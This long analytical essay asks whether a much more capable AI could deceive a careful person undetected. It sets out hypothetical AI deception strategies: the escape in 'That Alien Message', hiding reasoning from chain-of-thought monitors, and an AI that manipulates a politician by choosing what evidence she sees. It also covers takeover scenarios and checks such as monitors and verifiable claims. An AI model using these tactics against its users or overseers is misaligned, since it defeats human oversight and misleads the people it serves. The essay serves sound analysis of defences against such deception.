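# Could a much more intelligent AI deceive a careful person without being caught?

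## What the claim says and what it assumes

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often argue that a machine much more intelligent than the people around it could deceive them with little chance of getting caught. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, held that a confined mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that set it free. Thirty years later Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a television interviewer that an AI much smarter than people would be very good at manipulation because it would have learned it from them. The Conversation's *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans* starts from that remark.

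The claim matters because people do much of their supervision of AI by asking a system what it did, reading the answer and deciding whether to rely on it. *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) describes AI assistants that feed their users biased information and take on more and more decisions until they are effectively in control of large corporations. That scenario is possible only if the users fail to notice. The claim concerns what would happen if an AI tried to deceive someone, not whether it would want to.

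### The argument in four steps

The claim is that an AI could deceive a person if it reasons far better or faster than they do, and that the person would probably not find out in time to do anything about it. The argument has four premises, and the last is supposed to follow from the other three.

1. The AI has a large capability gap over the person, meaning that it reasons, plans and models other people much better or much faster.
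2. Skill at deception grows with that gap.
3. The person's means of checking do not grow with it.
4. So detection is unlikely.

The first premise mostly specifies which AI is under discussion. Nearly all the relevant research concerns the second and third premises, including lie-detection experiments and trials in which people or weaker AI systems judge the work of stronger systems.

Both are weaker than they look. Skill at deception might grow with the gap and then level off, because words may have only a limited effect on someone who is going to phone the bank anyway. The third premise, about checking, could be true and the conclusion still false. A bank statement shows that a payment was never made, however intelligent the person who claims to have made it, so this kind of check doesn't need to improve as the gap grows. The argument works only if catching a deception depends on matching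 the deceiver's intelligence, and how far it does is an empirical question. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that people who do not build AI systems daily badly underestimate how easily "clean-sounding stories" turn out wrong. He is discussing a related argument, that AI systems will inevitably seek power, but his warning applies here too.

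### Deception, persuasion and detection

To deceive someone is to deliberately cause them to believe something false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives roughly this as the traditional definition and draws two consequences from it: a lie that nobody believes is only an attempt to deceive, and a deceiver need not say anything false. Philosophers use the word "palter" for a true statement that creates a false belief. One of the entry's examples is Bill Clinton's "There is no improper relationship". The statement would have passed a fact-check, but Clinton used the present tense so that listeners would conclude there had never been one.

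"Deliberately" is harder to apply to a machine. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, sets intention aside and counts as deception any behaviour by which a system induces false beliefs and gets an outcome in line with its objectives. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) define a narrower category, strategic deception, in which a system can produce the true answer when its instructions or rewards favour that, and produces a false one when they favour that instead. This behavioural test can stand in for "deliberately" without a theory of machine minds. It also distinguishes deception from hallucination, in which a language model produces plausible falsehoods without this pattern. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines deception as a mismatch between a model's internal representations and its output. Read literally, that definition would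 exclude paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements, because a model could represent a sentence as true, write it, and still mislead.

Persuasion is broader than deception. It means changing someone's beliefs or actions through communication, whether the content is true or false. Jones and Bergen treat deception as a kind of manipulation, and manipulation as the covert kind of persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* likewise distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion and from coercion. If an AI changes minds by citing accurate evidence, there is no deception to detect. Experiments showing that AI persuades well are therefore only indirect evidence that it could deceive well, and even weaker evidence that nobody would notice.

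Detection means that the listener, or someone acting for the listener, recognises the deception in time to act. Suppose a caller posing as a solicitor persuades a house buyer on Monday to send the deposit to a new account, and on Tuesday the real solicitor asks where the money is. If the bank holds large payments for two days, the buyer cancels the payment, and the deception has been detected. If the payment cleared in seconds, the buyer still finds out on Tuesday but loses the deposit, so this doesn't count as detection. The caller's skill and the buyer's gullibility are the same in both cases. They determine whether the buyer is fooled at first, but detection also depends on someone else alerting the buyer and on the bank holding the payment long enough for the buyer to cancel it.

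Detecting lies also takes more than suspicion. Someone who calls every statement a lie catches every lie but also rejects every truth, so experimenters report both a hit rate (the share of lies called lies) and a false-alarm rate (the share of truths called lies).

The longer a deception has to continue, the more chances there are to expose it. If each lie carried an independent 1 percent risk of exposure, the chance of a hundred lies all going undetected would be 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. For three hundred lies, it would be about 5 percent. Real risks are not independent, because a listener who catches one lie re-examines everything else, and a deceiver who gets through the early months may have earned trust that protects later lies. Even so, deceiving someone in a single conversation is very different from deceiving them through a year of daily dealings, and writers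 who say that an AI "could deceive us" seldom specify which they mean.

### Three things that "smarter" can mean

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, uses the analogy of a better baker, who may make a cake faster, make more cakes, or make better ones. For deception, the useful division is between speed, quality of reasoning, and knowledge.

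A speed advantage means only doing the same thinking or writing in less time. A quality advantage is the ability to reach conclusions that the other side would not reach at any speed, such as a cleverer plan or a more accurate picture of what a particular listener will believe. Vinge had already made this distinction. He called the merely fast mind "weakly superhuman" and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through the equivalent of a thousand years of a dog's life, would arrive at a human insight.

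Knowledge is separate from the capability gap. An information asymmetry exists when one side knows facts relevant to the exchange that the other does not, and it can favour either side. Popular statements of the claim tend to blur the distinction between knowledge and capability. TechRadar's *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at emotional manipulation* reported remarks in which Hinton moved within a few sentences from AI knowing more than people, to AI winning any debate, to AI manipulating emotions better. Jones and Bergen are more careful, listing access to information, the rate and cost of producing text, and theory of mind (the ability to represent what somebody else believes) as separate reasons why language models might persuade well.

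Ordinary deception depends largely on what each person knows. A mechanic who falsely tells a physicist that her brake pads are worn out does not have to be smarter than her, because he has seen the pads and she has not. But she may have a receipt he does not know about for new pads fitted last month, which would expose his lie however intelligent he is. Similarly, a job applicant who lies about finishing his degree may not know that the employer calls the university, and a child who lies about brushing her teeth has not thought about the dry toothbrush.

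The same holds between a person and an AI. The AI knows its own aims, or at least whatever steers its output is inside it, where the person cannot see it. It also has far more general knowledge than any individual. But the person may have particular facts that general knowledge does not supply, such as records of earlier conversations, test questions they already know the answers to, or an account from a witness the AI has never heard of.

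*Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, an essay in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would be lethal, argues that people could not keep a capable AI believing something false. In its example, an AI taught that the earth is flat would run into contradictions and correct the error, much as scientists noticed that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's physics. That seems right for facts that are connected to many others. But the receipt in the glovebox is connected to almost nothing else, and a mechanic could know all of physics without being able to infer it.

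### The arithmetic of speed

Speed is the easiest advantage to quantify. The amount of thinking the AI fits into a pause is the length of the pause multiplied by how many times faster it thinks than the person.

| AI's speed relative to a person | Thinking time in a one-minute pause | Thinking time in a one-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 minutes | 10 days |
| 100 times | 1 hour 40 minutes | 100 days |
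| 1,000 times | about 17 hours | 2.7 years |
| 10,000 times | about a week | 27 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 1.9 years | 2,700 years |

Estimates of how much faster than a human an AI could think are loose, and the larger ones come from thought experiments. In a passage that Milan (2024) reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*, Bostrom imagines a mind at 10,000 times human speed that reads a book in seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Elsewhere he notes that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one, though a mind made of fast parts does not automatically think faster by the same factor. Amodei's estimates are lower. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he put powerful AI at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeated that range and then wrote of systems operating "hundreds of times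 faster than humans", from which he drew an advantage of only ten cognitive actions to one.

Existing models give a rough idea of the speed advantage. Models write in tokens, word fragments averaging about three quarters of an English word. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, writes 52.8 tokens a second, or about 40 words. People in conversation manage perhaps two and a half words a second, so the model is about 16 times as fast. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) reports that the chip company Cerebras runs OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, which is over 200 times the speed of speech. These figures measure writing speed. A model may need many more words than a person to work through the same problem, which would make its advantage in thinking speed smaller.

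A liar with 17 hours between one question and the next could list the questions likely to come and choose a story that survives most of them. The liar could also draft twenty versions of an answer, judge how the listener would take each, and check every new sentence against everything said so far. Human liars under pressure tend to make mistakes at this last step. A patient human could do all of this, and a swindler who spends a weekend preparing for one phone call has much the same advantage for the opening minutes. The fast AI does better later in the call because it can prepare again after every reply, while the swindler has to improvise.

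More time to think does not give the AI new facts. Amodei gives the example of particle physicists, who have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. Superintelligence would probably help them little, except perhaps in getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Similarly, if everything the AI has observed would look the same whether or not a house buyer already has an independent survey, the AI cannot work out whether she has one, however long it reasons from those observations. It can estimate the odds, or tell a story vague enough to be safe either way, though she may notice the vagueness. It can also try to find out by asking; Jones and Bergen point out that language models can question users and store the answers. A buyer who talks freely about what she has and hasn't checked gives the AI the information it lacks and loses her advantage.

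### The careful listener

A careful listener follows a policy against being deceived, which she sets in advance and applies whether or not a given message seems honest. Most discussions of the claim instead picture a person trying to see through the AI, but the policy requires no talent for spotting lies. People already use something like it with those they distrust, watching them closely and asking for "heaps of paperwork", as Katja Grace put it in Filan's interview *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*.

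An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on lying shows why a policy is better than suspicion alone. Pavel truthfully tells the distrustful Trofim that he is going to Pinsk. Trofim assumes this is a lie and concludes that Pavel is going to Minsk, as Pavel intended. Trofim could have gone to the station and looked, but he simply disbelieved Pavel instead. Anyone who can predict a listener's distrust can exploit it, and a speaker who understands minds better will predict it better.

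Delay is one of the policy's four tools. It gives the listener time to get outside evidence, such as a call from the real solicitor or a test result, and it defeats any deception that depends on urgency. It also gives the AI time to prepare. By the arithmetic above, if the listener sleeps on a decision for eight hours, an AI running at 1,000 times human speed gets the equivalent of eleven months. But the listener is waiting for evidence, not trying to out-think the AI, and the AI's thinking speed doesn't change when that evidence arrives.

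A person who consults a friend and an accountant draws on knowledge that the AI doesn't know they have. This helps much less if they both ask that same AI.

A careful person can also demand checkable evidence. A claim is checkable when the listener can test it with much less ability than it took to produce. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer on paper, however intelligent the finder was. The listener has no such easy test for "This merger will pay for itself in ten years." Whether the third premise holds probably depends more on how many of the claims that matter are checkable than on any fact about human shrewdness.

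The remaining defense is to refuse to act on a claim that the listener cannot check and nobody independent will vouch for. This means losing true and useful information that cannot be checked, and someone who always refused would get nothing from the AI. Refusing is also safe only where doing nothing is safe. A buyer who refuses to send a deposit keeps the money, but a town that refuses to act on an unproven flood warning may be doing what a deceiver who knew its policy wanted.

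## Arguments from speed, from animals and from human society

Informal arguments about AI deception usually compare the AI with something familiar, such as a prisoner who thinks faster than the guards or a person playing a trick on a dog. Each comparison also includes assumptions, often unstated, about what each side knows and can check. Those assumptions can determine whether the deception succeeds, regardless of any difference in intelligence.

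### Fast prisoners and slow guards

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, casts humanity as the AI in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, the average person on Earth has an IQ of 140 by present standards. One night the stars start to change brightness, one star every 1,005 milliseconds. People work out that the changes are a binary code from slow-thinking aliens who are simulating our universe on their computer. The humans decide to escape, and agree to pretend to be stupid until they have.

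| Stage | What the humans receive | What the aliens see |
|---|---|---|
| First grid | 4,194,304 bits, about half a megabyte, over a month and a half | Nothing, because the humans cannot reply |
| Later grids, ten years apart | Frames of a video in which tentacled beings try to teach the word "rock" | Nothing |
| Reply channel | The aliens' reactions to what the humans send | Answers that the humans have made to look simple |
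| Internet access | Network protocols and physics papers | Traffic that the humans have disguised |
| Escape | The help of one duped alien, who mixes some vials that come in the mail | Nothing that arouses suspicion |

The time from the aliens' first message to the escape is three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans, so the humans are about 60 billion times as fast as the aliens. At the 10 to 100 times human speed that Amodei suggested, an AI would have the equivalent of one to ten months in those three days.

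The humans are also cleverer than the aliens, not just faster, and there are billions of them. A commenter on *That Alien Message The Animation*, a 2024 video adaptation, added that the humans have a whole universe to compute and experiment with, whereas an AI has only the hardware its owners give it. The same commenter pointed out that the aliens have never met anything like the humans. People will have dealt with many weaker AIs before they meet a very powerful one, and some of those will have given them reason to be wary. Another commenter agreed that the analogy was poor but thought it a reasonable way to get a feel for AIs vastly more capable than people.

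Yudkowsky wrote the story to answer people who say that limited data limits what anyone can deduce. He agrees that there is a limit, since each new bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. But he thinks this limit is far beyond anything human scientists achieve, and that a superintelligence could be considering general relativity by the third frame of a video of a falling apple. He also mentions a limit that matters more for deception, which is that a bit carries no information about anything it is uncorrelated with. The laws of physics affect every frame of every video, so a few frames might reveal a lot about them. But a video of a rock may contain no trace of how a particular species makes decisions or what a particular guard is watching for. One of Yudkowsky's readers listed what a falling rock could reveal, from the strength of gravity to the colors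 its owners see. Another replied that such facts fit a wide range of psychologies, so a prisoner could not use them to work out how to manipulate anyone.

In the story, the aliens react to the humans' answers, and within half an hour of the aliens' time they agree to connect the humans to the internet. Getting that agreement is the main deception in the plot, but Yudkowsky never tells us what the humans said to get it. He had tried to demonstrate this step separately, in role-played "AI-box" games between people. The story is a good illustration of what a fast prisoner could do with a network connection, but it doesn't show that the prisoner could get one.

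The aliens also never look inside their computer. They could pause it after each message, study it for a week and then restart it. The humans would get no time to think during the pause, so the aliens wouldn't need to think as fast as the humans. If the aliens could read and understand the humans' thoughts, the conspiracy would fail at the first pause, but understanding those thoughts would be hard after a few million years of human plotting.

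Overseers can do some of this with present AI systems. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes automated monitors that read this text and flag suspicious cases so that someone can block or review the answer, but warns that the method is "not a panacea". Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more doubtful. In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, from the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that the written reasoning can mislead and that an AI has many other places to hide its thoughts. They add that nobody would know how to repair an AI that set off the alarm. Engineers might just retrain it until the alarm stopped, which could teach it to hide its thoughts better. The last objection is serious for anyone trying to build a trustworthy AI, but it matters less for a single deception, which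 people can foil by noticing it and not doing what the AI asks.

Holden Karnofsky summarizes Bostrom's version of the argument in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. A superintelligent AI would have "cognitive superpowers", which include hacking, making money, designing weapons and manipulating human psychology. It would also plan well enough never to attempt a takeover that people might detect and stop. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, because to avoid every detectable attempt, the AI has to know what people can detect. It can't learn who keeps a private log, for example, just by planning better.

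Karnofsky thinks AIs of roughly human ability would be dangerous enough through sheer numbers, so his argument doesn't rely on superpowers. He estimates that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. His scenario includes some deception, such as AIs that appear to be working hard for a company while using its servers for themselves. But he guesses that people would see some warning signs, and doubts that they could then stop the danger. Getting better at spotting lies wouldn't fix that, because the failure would be in acting on a threat people had already detected.

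### Dogs and cats

In the 2021 interview, Grace said that clever people who try to trick others often do badly. Filan answered that the relevant gap was more like the one between people and dogs. He said he wasn't especially good at tricking people but had tricked dogs. He granted that dogs are unusually trusting, but thought other animals could be tricked too.

Grace replied that many animals basically can't communicate and have few concepts. A dog that chases a ball its owner only pretended to throw can't ask another dog whether the ball left the hand. The owner is more intelligent, but the dog also has almost no way to check. A person can make a phone call, look at written records or ask other people what they remember.

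The dog comparison still raises a worry, because a dog on its way to the vet has no idea what an appointment is, let alone that the car is going to one. If an AI had ideas that no person has, people might not know what to ask or think of making the right checks. Still, many dogs refuse to get into the car after a few visits. They have learned that the trip ends badly without learning why. People could likewise judge an AI's advice by its results, provided that the bad results are visible and the first few are survivable.

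Grace also thought that fooling everybody over the long run was a different task from fooling somebody once. Filan suggested that an AI would have to trick some people and outrun the others. Grace accepted that some level of intelligence might be enough on its own, but thought this was less clear than people often assume.

Maciej Ceglowski's talk *Superintelligence* (2016), a critique of Bostrom's ideas, uses animals to argue against the view that greater intelligence guarantees control. If Stephen Hawking wants his cat in its carrier and the cat doesn't want to go, his enormous advantage in intelligence doesn't help. Even if he gave up physics to study cats, he might still be unable to talk it in. Einstein could have grabbed the cat, but he would have been using physical strength. Ceglowski also cites the Australian army's campaign against emus in the 1930s, in which soldiers with machine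 guns on trucks failed because the birds scattered.

One weakness of this example is that a treat can lure a cat into a carrier. The cat is also immune to argument only because it can't understand any, whereas people can. And Hawking would have had little evidence about how a cat thinks, while language models learn from a vast record of what people have written to one another, including deceptions. The example does show that a listener who won't move can defeat any amount of cleverness. Grace (2022) similarly notes in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that elephants do not rule gnats. But elephants don't communicate with gnats, so this is evidence about power and hardly any about deception.

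People may also be naturally harder to trick than dogs. *Risks from AI persuasion* mentions an evolutionary argument that there shouldn't be easy ways for an untrusted party to manipulate a human, presumably because people whom any stranger could manipulate left fewer descendants. A commenter on the forum essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* guessed that AI will overtake people much later at persuasion than at mathematics, because evolution has worked on human persuasion for a long time and hardly at all on mathematics. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have predicted that AI won't greatly outdo trained people at persuasion. If they are right, skill at deception levels off as the capability gap grows. But the evolutionary argument only covers parties whom people don't trust, and *Risks from AI persuasion* says that AI companions and assistants, with whom people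 may spend a lot of time, create a new opportunity for manipulation.

### Clever people who get caught

Grace said that clever tricksters sometimes do well for a while, but that people actively try to stop someone they no longer trust. Filan objected that rules always have gaps, because nobody thought of every terrible thing when making them, and that a very intelligent agent would find the best gaps. Grace answered that people often don't respect a loophole someone finds and change the rule on the spot. If so, the AI would have to get from looking harmless to being in control either very quickly or without anyone seeing the steps in between.

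This argument assumes that people discover the deception, since distrust and new rules follow from discovery. It is good reason to think that deceivers do badly once exposed, but much weaker evidence of how many are exposed.

A reader of the interview pointed out on a forum that successful deceivers never get counted, because nobody identifies them as deceptive. Suppose that a hundred people run frauds and investigators catch ten. The other ninety pass for honest businesspeople, so anyone who studies the known frauds sees only failures. The record would look the same if only ten people had tried it and investigators had caught them all. Telling these cases apart requires a way to learn the truth that doesn't depend on the deceiver slipping up, such as random audits of companies or an experiment in which the researcher knows who lied. The reader also thought that the fair comparison was with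 people who are exceptional in charm as well as in reasoning, and that the threat of punishment, which keeps a lot of human deception in check, would work differently on an AI.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes a similar disagreement between two friends. One thought there is "mostly an efficient market for power", in which people adapt to new tricks and push back, unlike a computer, which can be fine one minute and hacked the next. The other, who wrote the essay, replied that Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte took over countries anyway, and that an AI could back many such people and drop the ones who got nowhere. These are odd cases to use as evidence about undetected deception, because the essay points out that Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before carrying them out. Anyone could have read those plans, so their success shows that society's resistance can fail even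 when there is little to detect.

### One lie among much good advice

Ceglowski also recommends a defense against clever persuaders that he calls the outside view, which means ignoring the content of an argument and looking at its form and context. In his example, visitors in funny robes come to the door and make an unanswerable case that a UFO will arrive in two years, and the robes are a reason to doubt them. He supports this with an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who as a young man found one crank history after another completely convincing. Since the histories contradicted one another, Alexander decided that feeling convinced was not a good reason to believe something. The listener doesn't have to be as clever as the persuader to use this defense, but it works only if something about the situation, such as the robes, looks wrong.

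*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026), another forum essay, describes a hypothetical deceiver that gives no such sign. A busy politician relies on an AI that is nearly always right. She once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and her state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now it tells her that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. Over the next month her chief of staff mentions that the adviser has been away a lot, a think-tank report makes his record look bad, and constituents write in to demand the opposite of what he recommends. When she asks for evidence on the other side, the AI shows her the weakest it can find. Her half a dozen sources all lead back in some way to the same AI. The claim is surprising, but so were many others that turned out to be true, and she has no particular reason to doubt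 this one more than those.

The essay takes up three objections. The first is that governments will adopt AI too slowly for this to happen. The essay's reply is that adoption is well under way. In January 2026, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the AI model Grok would operate inside the Pentagon's network, and legislative staff already use AI to summarize bills.

Another objection is that people are stubborn about anything they have an incentive not to believe. But the politician has strong incentives to believe her AI, because it has served her well, the people around her rely on it too, and it can present almost any request as good for her re-election. The essay lists several influences on belief that an AI could exploit. It describes a general habit of seeking the truth as the hardest to exploit, but predicts that most officials won't make the effort.

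The remaining objection is that someone would expose the lie and the truth would prevail. The wronged adviser could protest, but he would be alone in disputing a month of accumulated evidence, and the AI decides much of what the politician sees. The essay's example of tobacco executives who kept saying that smoking was safe is a poor one, because they profited from the claim and may not have believed it. Rival AIs might expose the lie, but they might also collude with the liar or never come across it. If two AIs did argue in front of the politician, she might dismiss the disagreement as the sort of mistake AIs sometimes make. Officials who distrust their AIs would also work more slowly and fall behind those who don't.

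The AI succeeds because it has a record of good advice and controls what the politician reads. Very little depends on brilliant persuasion. She may think hard about everything she has seen before she decides, but the AI picked that evidence for her. In the scenario she never calls the adviser in or asks an outsider to look at his work. A careful listener would check more when more is at stake, and would want an independent source before dismissing a trusted colleague. Random spot checks would help her much less, because if she tested one claim in twenty, a single lie would get past her 95 percent of the time.

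Checking decisions according to their stakes works only if the lie affects a decision that looks important. The essay's author suggested in the comments that the damage might come from many decisions that are individually harmless but catastrophic together. That would be harder to catch, though the AI would have to deceive the person many more times.

In the same discussion, a commenter raised the most useful doubt about the argument by comparing such AIs to human technical advisers, who often exaggerate the threats in their own field. The commenter said that politicians trust these advisers too much or too little, but democracy has survived. The commenter expected something worse only if events became so hard to follow that decision-makers had to defer to their advisers on nearly everything. The author replied that a human adviser reaches few decision-makers and leaves them to do most of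 the thinking about whom to believe, whereas an AI would be adviser, assistant and filter all at once. The commenter agreed that people would be strongly tempted to defer to AIs that strong, but thought it odd to call this persuasion.

That description of the problem seems right to me, if "persuasion" means skill with words. The politician can't check the AI because she has given it the job of finding things out.

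 Capability comes into it indirectly, since she would not have given that job to a poor adviser.

### A helper for the listener

One remedy is a second AI that works for the listener. Grace argues that advanced AI should be compared with people who have the best AI tools of the day, and imagines a future in which "incredible virtual prosecutors meet incredible virtual defense attorneys" and little changes. The deceiver's success would then depend on how much more capable it is than the listener's AI, and that gap might be small or nonexistent.

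Suppose an AI chooses a message because it predicts that the listener will draw a false conclusion from it. An equally capable helper that reads the message first can make the same prediction and warn the listener. The helper only has to see that the message would leave the listener worse informed, not prove what the sender intended. If the helper runs as fast as the sender, the sender also loses its speed advantage. The helper can also track errors over time, and if a year of small errors all favor the same party, they are unlikely to be due to chance.

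For this to work, the helper has to be both capable and trustworthy, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a helper can be both. They think a weak monitor will miss too much, and one strong enough to understand a dangerous AI is likely to be dangerous itself. The helper also has to be independent of the AI it is checking. Kellogg and colleagues studied 72 employees of the consulting firm BCG, and MIT Sloan reports that when users tried to validate a model's answers by questioning it, the model pushed its suggestions harder, even when the suggestions were wrong. The model may not have intended to deceive anyone, but the result is a good reason not to use an AI to check its own advice. The helper's warning also has to reach the listener, which it may not if the deceiving AI manages her inbox.

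Even a perfect helper would only match the deceiver's ability, and the deceiver could still know more. An AI might draft a hundred messages, predict how the listener would take each one, and send the most misleading. The helper sees only the message that was sent, which an honest writer could also have written. The helper also can't tell by reasoning alone whether the politician's adviser really has been neglecting his job, because somebody has to go and ask him.

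## Formal models of a better-informed speaker

An owner who fools a dog is both smarter and better informed than the dog, so the example can't show which advantage mattered. Since the early 1980s, economists have isolated the role of information with models in which a speaker and a listener both reason perfectly, and each knows that the other does. The two differ only in what they know or in who decides what they will find out, so anything the speaker gains must come from controlling information.

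Three models cover most of the subject. Frechette (2017) sorts them by whether the listener can verify a message and whether the speaker commits in advance to a way of reporting.

| Model | Can the listener verify messages? | Does the speaker commit in advance? | What the listener learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | No | No | A rough version of the truth |
| Disclosure | Yes | No | Everything, if she knows what the speaker holds |
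| Bayesian persuasion | No | Yes | As much as suits the speaker |

### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is communication that has no direct effect on the speaker's payoff and that the listener cannot verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker who observes a number and sends a message to a listener, who then takes an action that affects them both.

Suppose a financial adviser knows the share θ of a client's savings that should go into stocks, where θ is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The client chooses a share a, and her payoff is −(a − θ)², so she wants to match θ exactly. The adviser's payoff is −(a − θ − b)², where b is his bias. If b = 0.1, he wants her to hold ten percentage points more in stocks than she should, perhaps because he earns commission. The client knows the size of his bias.

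He can't tell her the exact figure. If she believed him, he would add ten points. If she subtracted ten, he would add twenty, and so on without end. But he can credibly say something vaguer. Suppose he says only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at x. After "low" the client chooses the middle of the lower range, x/2, and after "high" she chooses (1 + x)/2. An adviser who sees θ exactly at the line must be indifferent between the two messages, so the share he wants, x + 0.1, has to lie halfway between her two choices:

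x + 0.1 = (1 + 2x)/4, which gives x = 0.3.

The client therefore holds 15 percent in stocks after "low" and 65 percent after "high". At θ = 0.3 the adviser would like 40 percent, which is 25 points from either. He prefers 15 percent when θ is below 0.3 and 65 percent when it is above, so he has no reason to lie about which side θ is on.

A third message is impossible with this bias. The same indifference condition makes each range 4b wider than the one below it, or 0.4 here. Three ranges would need a total length of at least 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the scale is only 1 long. Smaller biases allow more messages.

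| Speaker's bias | Most messages that can carry meaning | Share of the listener's uncertainty (variance) removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.3 | 1, so talk is useless | 0% |

Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, the speaker in every equilibrium reveals only which range the number falls in. In a corrigendum, Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected false statements in one of the proofs, but the theorem holds.

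The client is not misled on average. When she hears "high", she expects θ to be 0.65, which is its average over many such cases. She can still be badly wrong in a single case. If θ is 0.35, she will hold 30 points too much, but she will hold too little as often as too much. Her suspicion also hurts the adviser. His average loss is 0.041, and it would be only 0.010 if he could make himself tell the truth. More time to think would not help him, because she would believe nothing from him except "low" or "high".

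The client can do better by setting a policy in advance. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes a result by Goltsman and colleagues that a listener gains if she can commit to letting an arbitrator turn the speaker's messages into decisions. A simple rule of this kind is to let the adviser pick any share up to 90 percent. He then takes his ten extra points whenever the cap allows, but she benefits from what he knows, and her average squared error falls from 0.031 to 0.009. The rule helps her as long as she is right about his bias.

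People in laboratory experiments are somewhat more honest than the theory predicts. In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009), less information got through as the two sides' interests diverged, and average earnings were close to the predicted ones. But the senders' messages were more informative than predicted. This extra honesty may provide some of the protection listeners have in daily life, and an AI need not share it.

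### Disclosure and silence

Suppose the speaker can withhold information but cannot lie, because anyone can check his statements afterwards. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box that might hold up to 100 apples. If the seller says "there are at least six apples", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". By the same reasoning, if the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore gets the lowest price consistent with what he says, so he gains nothing by withholding information.

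Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one. The buyer assumes that anything he conceals is bad, so his best response is to report everything. She can apply this rule without being good at reading people. But Milgrom notes that the rule assumes she can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", and buyers usually can't.

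Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why company managers withhold earnings forecasts that would move the share price. If investors always took silence as bad news, managers with anything but the worst forecast would publish. One explanation is that investors don't know whether a manager has a forecast at all.

A house sale shows how much room this gives the seller. Let the house be worth anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and let there be a 50 percent chance that the seller has a survey that reveals its value. He can show it or say nothing. If t is the price a buyer pays after silence, a seller whose survey comes out above t will show it, and one whose survey comes out below t will hide it. The silent sellers are then a mixture of those without a survey, whose houses average 50, and those hiding a survey, whose houses average t/2. The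 buyer's price has to match the average of the mixture:

t = (50 + (t/100)(t/2)) / (1 + t/100), which gives t ≈ 41.

The buyer pays the right price on average, but a seller who hides a survey gets 41 for a house worth about 21 on average. She can't detect this, because a seller who never had a survey would be silent too. If the buyer is 90 percent sure the seller has a survey, he can hide only values below 24, and if she is 99 percent sure, only values below 9.

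A listener is safer the better she knows what the speaker knows, and this may be particularly hard to know with AI. A customer can be confident that a mechanic who has just had the wheels off has seen the brake pads, but it is much harder to tell whether an AI reading a contract noticed a clause that it didn't mention. If she assumed that a very capable AI notices everything, she would treat its silence as evidence that it was hiding something bad, and would wrongly mark down good contracts whenever the AI had honestly missed something.

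Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only a small number of facts, k, so the salesman reports the k most favorable. Suppose a product has had ten tests, with every score from 0 to 100 equally likely, and the salesman reports the best three, 91, 82 and 73. A naive buyer assumes the product averages 82. A sceptical buyer reasons that the other seven scores are no higher than 73 and average about 36. She therefore estimates an overall average of about 50, which is a fair estimate even though she has seen only three of the ten scores.

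Her correction depends on knowing that there were ten tests. If she thought there had been only three, she would accept 82 without correcting it and be misled by scores that were all true. An AI that reads thousands of documents for someone and passes on three is in the salesman's position, and that person will rarely know how many of the others supported the opposite conclusion.

### Choosing what evidence will exist

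In the third model, the speaker starts out knowing no more than the listener but decides what they will both find out. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, use the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both think there is a 30 percent chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to make the right decision, while the prosecutor wants a conviction regardless of guilt. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and is legally required to report the full outcome.

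If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If he chooses an investigation that fully reveals whether the defendant is guilty, she convicts 30 percent of the time. His best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent, and the judge convicts all 60.

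| | Report points to guilt | Report points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
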